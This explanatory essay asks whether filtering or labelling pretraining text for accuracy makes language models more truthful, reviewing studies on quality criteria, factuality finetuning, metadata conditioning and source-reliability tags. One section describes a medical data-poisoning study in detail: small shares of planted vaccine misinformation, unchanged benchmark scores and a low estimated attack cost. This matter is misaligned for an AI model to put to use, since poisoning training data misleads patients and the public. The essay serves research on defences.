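Very few pretraining experiments seem to select text for accuracy and then measure truthfulness. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer than most in *DataMan*. They asked GPT-4 why a language model had predicted some texts unusually well and others unusually badly, and turned its answers into 13 criteria, including "Accuracy". GPT-4 then rated 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reproduce the ratings, which it did with nearly 80 percent accuracy on average.

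For each criterion, the team trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion highly rated tokens, while preserving the mix of sources and subject areas. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Text selected for | Average of ten tests | Natural Questions and MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random text) | 44.9 | 14.9 |
| Accuracy | 47.7 | 16.6 |
| Creativity | 47.7 | 15.2 |
| Style consistency | 48.7 | 16.2 |
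| Structural standardization | 47.4 | 17.1 |

Selecting for accuracy raised the average by 2.8 points, but selecting for creativity raised it by as much, and selecting for a consistent style raised it by more. On the two knowledge tests, accuracy ranked fourth of the 13 criteria. Differences of a point or less between models this small are hard to interpret, but these results don't suggest that selecting for accuracy was especially effective.

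The name "Accuracy" may also overstate what the criterion measures. The criterion came from an analysis of what makes text predictable, so a high rating need not mean that a page's claims are true. None of the ten tests measured whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. It is also unclear whether Gaperon's classifier, which had accuracy among its six criteria, selects for true claims.

### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

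The question may be impossible to answer with ordinary benchmarks. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues, from neurosurgeon Eric Oermann's team at NYU Langone, published a poisoning study in *Nature Medicine*. They used fluent medical misinformation rather than the gibberish or company preferences used in the experiments described above.

According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, researchers generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours and planted misinformation in The Pile, a widely used training dataset that includes medical research. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with false claims about vaccines, using 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 percent.

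TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning. An unpoisoned model also makes mistakes, so the increase in errors is more informative than the total. The poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the planted articles had not targeted. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would require 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

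The poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from such findings that benchmark scores cannot be the main sign that a medical model is safe. If adding falsehoods to the training data doesn't lower a benchmark score, filtering them out may not raise it. The scores from Essential-Web and DataMan therefore can't show whether an accuracy filter made a model more truthful.

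Alber and colleagues also built a defence with biomedical knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). A program can compare a text's claims with these triples. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the defence caught 91.9 percent of the harmful responses (its recall) and that 81.3 percent of the responses it flagged were harmful (its precision).

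The check screened the model's answers, not its training data. The planted articles went into a finished dataset, so the study doesn't show whether any filter would have stopped them. Training data would also be harder to check this way, because a web page may be much longer than a chatbot's answer to a medical question and may cover several subjects, most of which lack the large collections of facts that experts have compiled for medicine.

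### Checking against documents and against a model's beliefs

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford filtered training text claim by claim, though on a small scale and for finetuning rather than pretraining. Finetuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. The researchers finetuned three chat models, two with 7 billion parameters and one of similar size, to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself.

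One program split each text into single claims, a filter removed some of them, and another model joined the remaining claims into prose. The researchers compared two filters:

- The external filter used a checking model called MiniCheck. It kept a claim if MiniCheck gave a probability above 50 percent that the Wikipedia article on the subject supported it.
- The internal filter used the numbers that the chat model computes while it processes a claim. A simple classifier, called a probe, predicted from these numbers whether the claim was supported. The researchers treat this prediction as a measure of what the model believes.

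The internal filter depends partly on documents, because the researchers trained the probe on MiniCheck's results for other people, plots and medical terms. They also kept the same number of claims in every condition, since shorter texts tend to contain fewer errors.

For one of the models, Mistral, the table gives the percentage of claims in its new answers that Wikipedia supported:

| Training text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
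|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9 | 34.4 | 56.8 |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Model's own text, random claims kept | 53.4 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| Model's own text, external filter | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
| Model's own text, internal filter | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

When the models trained on their own text, the internal filter gave results 0.1 to 7.9 points better than the external one for all three models and all three subjects. This is surprising because the text that passed the internal filter contained more errors, and because MiniCheck also graded the final answers, which should have favored the external filter, which was based on MiniCheck.

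The researchers' explanation is that training a model to recite unfamiliar facts may teach it to make confident claims about unfamiliar things. Consistent with this, the internal filter generally helped most with people, plots and terms that are rare in web text.

Some of the improvement came from making fewer claims. Before finetuning, Mistral made about 63 claims per biography, roughly 19 of them supported. The best version made between 10 and 11, about 8 of them supported, and declined to answer 29 percent of the time. The results with the random filter show that brevity explains only part of the gain. But the internal filter also tended to keep less detailed claims, and a sentence like "she was a Canadian painter" is less likely to be wrong than one that gives a date and a street address.

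There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to pretraining. A model gets its knowledge in pretraining, and finetuning mostly changes which parts of that knowledge it expresses. If developers kept only the text that an older model rated as true, they would throw out new discoveries and little-known facts along with the errors. The researchers say that their method gives useful answers only if the model already has some knowledge of the subject; a model with none would just learn to decline to answer.

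A model may also judge claims by how plausible they sound. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which models read examples of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then judged common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility instead of improving steadily. A filter based on such a model could delete an accurate page about Mercury and keep pages that repeat common misconceptions.

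### How much false text there is

If the web contained very little false text, even an excellent filter would have little to remove. Mohri and colleagues made a brief count. They took exam questions from four MMLU subjects with distinctive vocabulary, searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords, and asked GPT-5-mini whether each page supported the right answer, refuted it, or did neither. These are the average numbers of pages per question:

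| Subject | Support | Refute | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Among the pages that took a side, between 6 and 8 percent were wrong in three of the four subjects, and none were wrong in world religions.

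The count is weak evidence about the web as a whole. Few people have a motive to spread falsehoods about college biology, and the four subjects leave out vaccines, diets, elections and wars. A page counted as refuting only if it contradicted the answer to one question, so the count missed its other errors. One model made all the judgements, and the pages date from before 2023. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that Common Crawl contains conspiracy theories and offer the count only as initial evidence that harmful falsehoods are relatively rare.

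The effect of false pages also depends on whether they repeat the same error. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) considers a question that half of the training text answers correctly. If the other half is spread evenly over ten different errors, a model that reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50 percent and each wrong answer 5 percent. If all the false pages make the same error, the right and wrong answers each get 50 percent. Scattered mistakes therefore do much less damage than a popular myth or a propaganda campaign that fills the same number of pages.

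Mohri and colleagues' theory of filtering, in which a model's answer is a weighted vote of similar training examples, shows where an accuracy filter would help. Take a checker that keeps 95 percent of the right examples and 20 percent of the wrong ones:

| Right answer's share before filtering | Share after filtering |
|---|---|
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 98% |
| 99% | 99.8% |

The benefit is large for contested questions and tiny for settled ones. The vote includes only examples that resemble the question, so the result depends on how the filter treats pages on that subject. A checker that is accurate overall can still do harm on a particular question. Suppose 30 percent of the pages about a popular misconception are correct, but the checker rates the misconception as true. If it keeps 40 percent of the correct pages and 90 percent of the wrong ones, the correct share falls from 30 to 16 percent.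 Mohri and colleagues warn that a very strict filter, such as one that removes 99 percent of the data, may delete almost every correct example on a subject and leave the model worse off, even if the filter was designed to select for accuracy.

A model trained only on true text would still make some factual errors. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that models make factual mistakes mainly because some facts appear far more often than others. In their example, the statement that brand A's shoes are red appears in the training text a thousand times as often as the statement that brand B's shoes are blue. Both statements are true, but the model learns to associate shoes with red and gets brand B's color wrong.

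Their remedy is further training, not filtering. They find the wrong answers to which a model assigns the highest probability, then train it to assign a higher probability to the right ones. On PopQA, a test that includes many little-known facts, this raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 13 to 38 percent, compared with 30 percent for ordinary further training. The experiment did not vary the amount of false text, so it doesn't show that such text is harmless. But it suggests that an accuracy filter would not fix a large class of errors.

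### Why most flagged documents may be true

When falsehoods are rare, even a fairly good checker mostly flags the wrong documents. Suppose that 2 percent of a million documents are false, and that a checker catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest:

| | False | Not false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 16,000 | 49,000 | 65,000 |
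| Kept | 4,000 | 931,000 | 935,000 |

Only 16,000 of the 65,000 flagged documents, or about 25 percent, are false. For half of the flagged documents to be false, the checker would have to wrongly flag 1.6 percent of true documents instead of 5 percent.

Deleting every flagged document would reduce the share of false ones from 2 to 0.4 percent and also remove 5 percent of the accurate ones. If the wrong flags fell at random, that loss would matter little to developers who already discard nine tenths of their pool. But the wrong flags would probably fall mostly on pages about new findings, minority views and surprising truths, which a model can't learn about elsewhere.

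The 81.3 percent precision reported by Alber and colleagues can't be applied directly to web text, because it depends on what share of the tested responses were harmful. If half of them were, the check wrongly flagged about 21 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, only 8 percent of its flags would be right in a collection with 2 percent harmful text. If a fifth of the responses were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the harmless ones, and 26 percent of its flags would be right in the same collection.

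Checkers are much more useful where falsehoods are common. Among the 200 articles from unreliable outlets in the example above, 60 are false and 140 are true. The checker that catches 80 percent of false articles and wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones would flag 48 of the false articles and 7 of the true ones. Blocking these outlets would remove 12 more false articles, but also 133 more true ones. Using a source list to decide where to check therefore looks better than using either method alone, if the checker does as well on these outlets as elsewhere.

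Checking single claims creates a further difficulty. If a page makes 30 true claims and the checker wrongly flags each with a probability of 5 percent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79 percent

A rule that deletes any page with a flagged claim would therefore delete most long, accurate pages. Developers could remove only the flagged claims, as the finetuning researchers did, but they would then need another model to repair the text.

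### What checking costs

Labelling whole documents is practical with a small model. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that its labels took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or a week on 512 GPUs. The small model was 50 times as fast as the larger one it imitated, so the larger one would have needed about 4.5 million GPU-hours.

Ratings from a leading commercial model cost far more. Peng and colleagues paid $13,858 to have GPT-4 rate 35,700 documents, or about 39 cents each. At that price, rating Essential-Web's 23.6 billion documents would cost about $9 billion, though cheaper models have appeared since.

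Checking the same collection claim by claim would take about 700 billion checks, at 30 claims per page. Each check would also require a trusted document on the page's subject. The finetuning researchers had such documents because they chose subjects with Wikipedia articles. For most pages, somebody would have to find one first, and for many none exists.

### Disputes, fiction and refutations

A document check measures whether a source supports a claim, so it can misjudge whether the claim is true. The finetuning researchers note that some claims their checker rejected were true but missing from the article. A 2015 page that names David Cameron as Britain's prime minister was correct at the time but contradicts a current encyclopedia. On disputed questions, such as how a higher minimum wage affects employment, a checker would reject claims that contradict whichever source its developers trusted.

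Novels contain many false statements that readers aren't meant to believe. A filter that treated these as errors would remove most fiction, and with it much of what a model can learn about dialogue and human motives. Developers could exempt fiction, but the filter would then need to distinguish it from fabricated news reports, which are also invented. Recipes, questions and poems often make no factual claim that a checker could test.

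Refutations are the most awkward case. A fact-check of the article about Germany starving unvaccinated people has to repeat the claim to deny it. If the program that splits text into claims drops the words "it is false that", the checker will flag the fact-check for the error it corrects. In the voting model, deleting such pages removes votes for the right answer. The language model would then learn mostly from copies of the original story that the filter missed.

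## Labelling sources instead of removing text

A filter can only keep or delete a page, which is a problem when a fact-check repeats a false story. Developers could instead keep doubtful text and put a source label in front of each document, so that the model can learn how the sources differ.

Large models tolerate plain junk, but the words "The capital of Australia is" don't show them whether Canberra or Sydney will follow. A source label might. Suppose that reliable sites supply 80 percent of the pages on the subject and name Canberra 99 percent of the time, while unreliable sites supply the rest and name it 54 percent of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies gives Canberra a probability of 99 percent after a reliable site's label. Without a label, it has to average over the possible sources:

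P(answer | question) = Σ P(source | question) × P(answer | source, question)

= 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90

A model trained without any labels would also give 90 percent. Labels in the training data therefore improve unlabelled answers only if they change how much the model learns from each source, or if the model can guess a reliable source from the wording of the question.

### Biographies with and without a tag

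Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a label changes how much a model learns. They invented people, gave each one a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and turned these facts into sentences. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate from a model's recall how many bits it must have stored. Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one when each fact appeared 100 times.

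The researchers then mixed the useful biographies with junk, which made up seven eighths of the training text. The junk was biographies of other people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, so the same person seldom appeared twice. In some runs, every useful biography also began with the same special token, whose meaning the model had to learn during training.

| Training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful knowledge stored, compared with no junk |
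|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 100% |
| Junk, no tag | 100 | as little as 5% |
| Junk, no tag | 300 | about 33% |
| Junk, no tag | 1,000 | about 77% |
| Junk, useful text tagged | 100 | about 50% |
| Junk, useful text tagged | 300 | about 100% |

The tag presumably helped so much because nothing else in a useful biography distinguished it from junk. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that adding the site's name to every web page would have the same effect, because a model could learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge.

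But the junk was no less true than the useful text and differed only in how often its facts recurred. When the researchers drew the junk from just 1,000 people, so that it repeated the same facts constantly, it did no harm. By this standard, a site that repeats one myth in many different wordings is a useful source, and a tag might help the model memorise the myth.

### Tags with a record of being right

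In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tied their tags more closely to truth. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. Definitions stated who a string stood for, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and separate questions and answers gave facts about that person, such as that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did.

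In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new strings but saw no questions about them. The definitions were split equally among the reliable tag, the unreliable tag and a tag the model had never seen. The model later answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned from later text. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

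When the researchers asked the model directly who a string stood for, it did better on definitions with the unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable one. This complicates the idea that the model had learned to favour the reliable tag. On that test, it seems to have learned to discount the bad source rather than to favour the good one. The researchers could not explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages.

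"Reliable" in this experiment also meant agreeing with the rest of the training data. If most web pages repeat a misconception, a site that corrects it would look unreliable on that subject.

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) later finetuned models on documents that described a claim and explicitly flagged it as false, and the models came to believe the claim. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, an article about the study, the models showed belief in such claims 88.6 percent of the time on average. The beliefs persisted even when the documents were attributed to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website.

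The two studies' results are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on questions whose answers showed which tag marked reliable definitions, but it still absorbed some of the unreliable ones. A label may have little effect unless the training data also shows whether the text it marks is reliable. Finetuning on a few invented claims is also probably a harsher test of labelling than pretraining, where other pages contradict many of the false claims.

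### Style as a sign of a truthful writer

Most users ask a question without naming a source. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models then infer one. In their account, a model groups writers who share features into "personas". One persona consists of writers who tend to be truthful, and the model answers truthfully when the prompt resembles their text. The researchers suggest formality and agreement on certain facts as possible shared features.

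If formality is the main feature, style could mislead a model much as it misleads a filter. Suppose that reliable and unreliable writers produce equal amounts of text, and that 90 percent of the reliable text is formal but only 40 percent of the unreliable text. After a formal question, the probability of a reliable source is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 69 percent

and after a casual question it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or 14 percent. With the accuracy figures used above for Canberra, the model would give the right answer a probability of 85 percent when the question was formal and 60 percent when it was casual. It would also group a well-written propaganda site with newspapers unless the site's claims gave it away. Unlike a filter, though, the model would still have read the cook's casual explanation of boiling water, and it could learn from other clues that the cook is usually right.

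Joshi and colleagues' evidence suggests that some shared feature exists but does not show what it is. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A simple classifier could predict whether a chat model's answer would be truthful from the model's internal activations after it had read the question but before it answered, with an F1 score of about 65 percent. The researchers think the activations probably reflected the question's style or a false assumption in it.

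They also finetuned the model on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones. Human judges rated 58 percent of its answers truthful, up from 32 percent. Finetuning on ordinary trivia did not help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. The model may have improved partly by learning to say "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a different set of misconceptions, the score rose only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error, although finetuning on false answers lowered it to 31 percent.

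To control the training data completely, the team trained small models on arithmetic by invented authors, some of whom misused symbols, such as subtracting where they should add. The models could answer correctly for a truthful author on a symbol they had never seen that author use, but only if the training data contained a group of authors who were truthful about nearly everything. When each author was right about different symbols, the models tended to give wrong answers even for an author who had used every other symbol correctly. Each equation began with its author's name, so the experiment did not test whether a model can recognise truthful authors by style. Asking a model the TruthfulQA questions in both formal and casual wording would be a more direct test.

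### Web addresses in pretraining

These experiments used invented data or finetuning, but developers have put source labels on real pretraining text since at least 2019, when CTRL's developers used them to control what the model wrote. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested whether such labels also help a modern model learn more from the same amount of text. For the first 90 percent of training, they put the name of the source website in front of each document and trained the model to predict only the text after it. They left the names out of the last 10 percent, because a model trained only on labelled text did much worse without labels.

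A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of a standard model trained on 240 billion. Replacing every site name with a random string worked equally well, so the labels only had to show which documents belonged together, without recognisable names such as Wikipedia's. Short descriptions of each document's topic worked about as well as site names, which suggests that the benefit comes from sorting the text into groups of almost any kind rather than specifically from learning which sites are accurate.

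Unlike most work on quality filters, this study did measure truthfulness, since TruthfulQA was one of its ten tests. These are the scores in percent:

| Parameters | Training text | Standard training | Training with site names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
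| 8 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |

Site names raised the score at one model size, on all three datasets, and lowered it slightly at the other three sizes. The test has only about 800 questions, so each score has a standard error of nearly two points. Only the gain on C4 is clearly larger than that, and each result comes from a single training run.

The same experiment provides a rare measurement of how a quality classifier affects truthfulness. When Gao and colleagues filtered the DCLM text again with the DCLM classifier, keeping the top 70 percent, the TruthfulQA score of the 1.6-billion-parameter model rose from 35.2 to 37.8. But training on 80 billion more tokens without the extra filtering also gave 37.8. The standard model had scored 39.1 after a tenth of its training, so its final score of 35.2 may have been a low point. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the classifier removed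 falsehoods.

A label can also go in the prompt. Adding an invented web address containing the words "fact check" raised the labelled model's TruthfulQA score from 38.5 to 40.1. It raised the standard model's score slightly more, from 35.2 to 37.1, although that model had never trained with labels. The address may have worked like any other words that suggest careful writing.

### Later tests of metadata

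Follow-up studies found that the benefit of labels depends on how people use the model. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated sentences from 32 artificial grammars and labelled half of the training sentences with the grammar used. They then gave the models unlabelled openings to complete. With an opening of five tokens, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical sentence 81 percent of the time, and one trained with full labels never did. With 25 tokens, the two performed about equally well. The model trained with labels was worse at inferring the source from a few words. If the same holds for web text, training with labels could make a model worse at judging from a short question what kind of source should answer it.

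*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports a similar pattern on real text, in models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on FineWeb-Edu. Labelling the training text with full web addresses improved test scores when the prompt included five worked examples, but made almost no difference with no examples. The team could not reproduce the gains from Gao and colleagues' schedule, possibly because the data, models and test software differed.

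Their tests did not include TruthfulQA. They had GPT-4o rate the models' continuations of health and history prompts on four criteria, including correctness, but reported only a combined score. One published example shows that a reputable label can change the subject without making the claims true. Steered with the address of the medical news site Medical Xpress, the model continued "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries that included insulin, which researchers discovered in Toronto.

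The same laboratory later found that quality scores can also work as labels. In its first study, FineWeb-Edu scores rounded to whole numbers had not helped. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used scores in steps of a tenth of a point and matched the standard model's results with 40 percent less text. None of its nine tests measured truthfulness. Such labels would also sort documents partly by style, since rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia can by itself raise its educational score.

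### Faked labels, mixed sources and small sites

A web address is harder to fake than a writing style, because the crawler records where it found each page. But the planted comments in the poisoning experiments would carry the address of whatever site hosted them, and somebody could buy a trusted site's old address. Where a label is just text added to a prompt, anyone who controls the prompt can change it. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes swapping "high" and "low" reliability labels on evidence without changing the evidence. The models' confidence and their decisions to search further followed the labels in 49 of 50 comparisons. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that read both images and text find some news brands more credible than others, and warns that people could exploit this to make false content seem credible.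 Random strings in place of site names would at least be hard for outsiders to guess, and they worked just as well in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) points out that an outlet's reliability can also vary with the topic and over time, and *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes the same caveat in Learn2Discern, a recent benchmark of source trust. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, when each tag was a correct guide 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more readily than right definitions with the unreliable one. A model could likewise absorb a trusted newspaper's occasional errors more readily than correct statements from a less trusted source.

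Real sources also differ less in reliability than those tags did. In the earlier illustration, unreliable outlets were wrong in 30 percent of their articles, while the unreliable tag was wrong 95 percent of the time. The tags had no effect when they were right only half the time. Realistic differences between outlets might therefore produce a much weaker effect than in the experiment.

Models may misuse even a clear statement of a source's reliability. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that two models were told that a source of answers to multiple-choice questions was right 0 percent of the time. Both moved towards the source's answers when they should have avoided them.

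Source labels are also less useful for small sites, because a model needs many pages from a site to learn how accurate that site is. In the DCLM data, sites with more than about 100 documents supply 65 percent of the text. The other 35 percent comes from smaller sites, and for their pages a model would have to rely on other features, including style.
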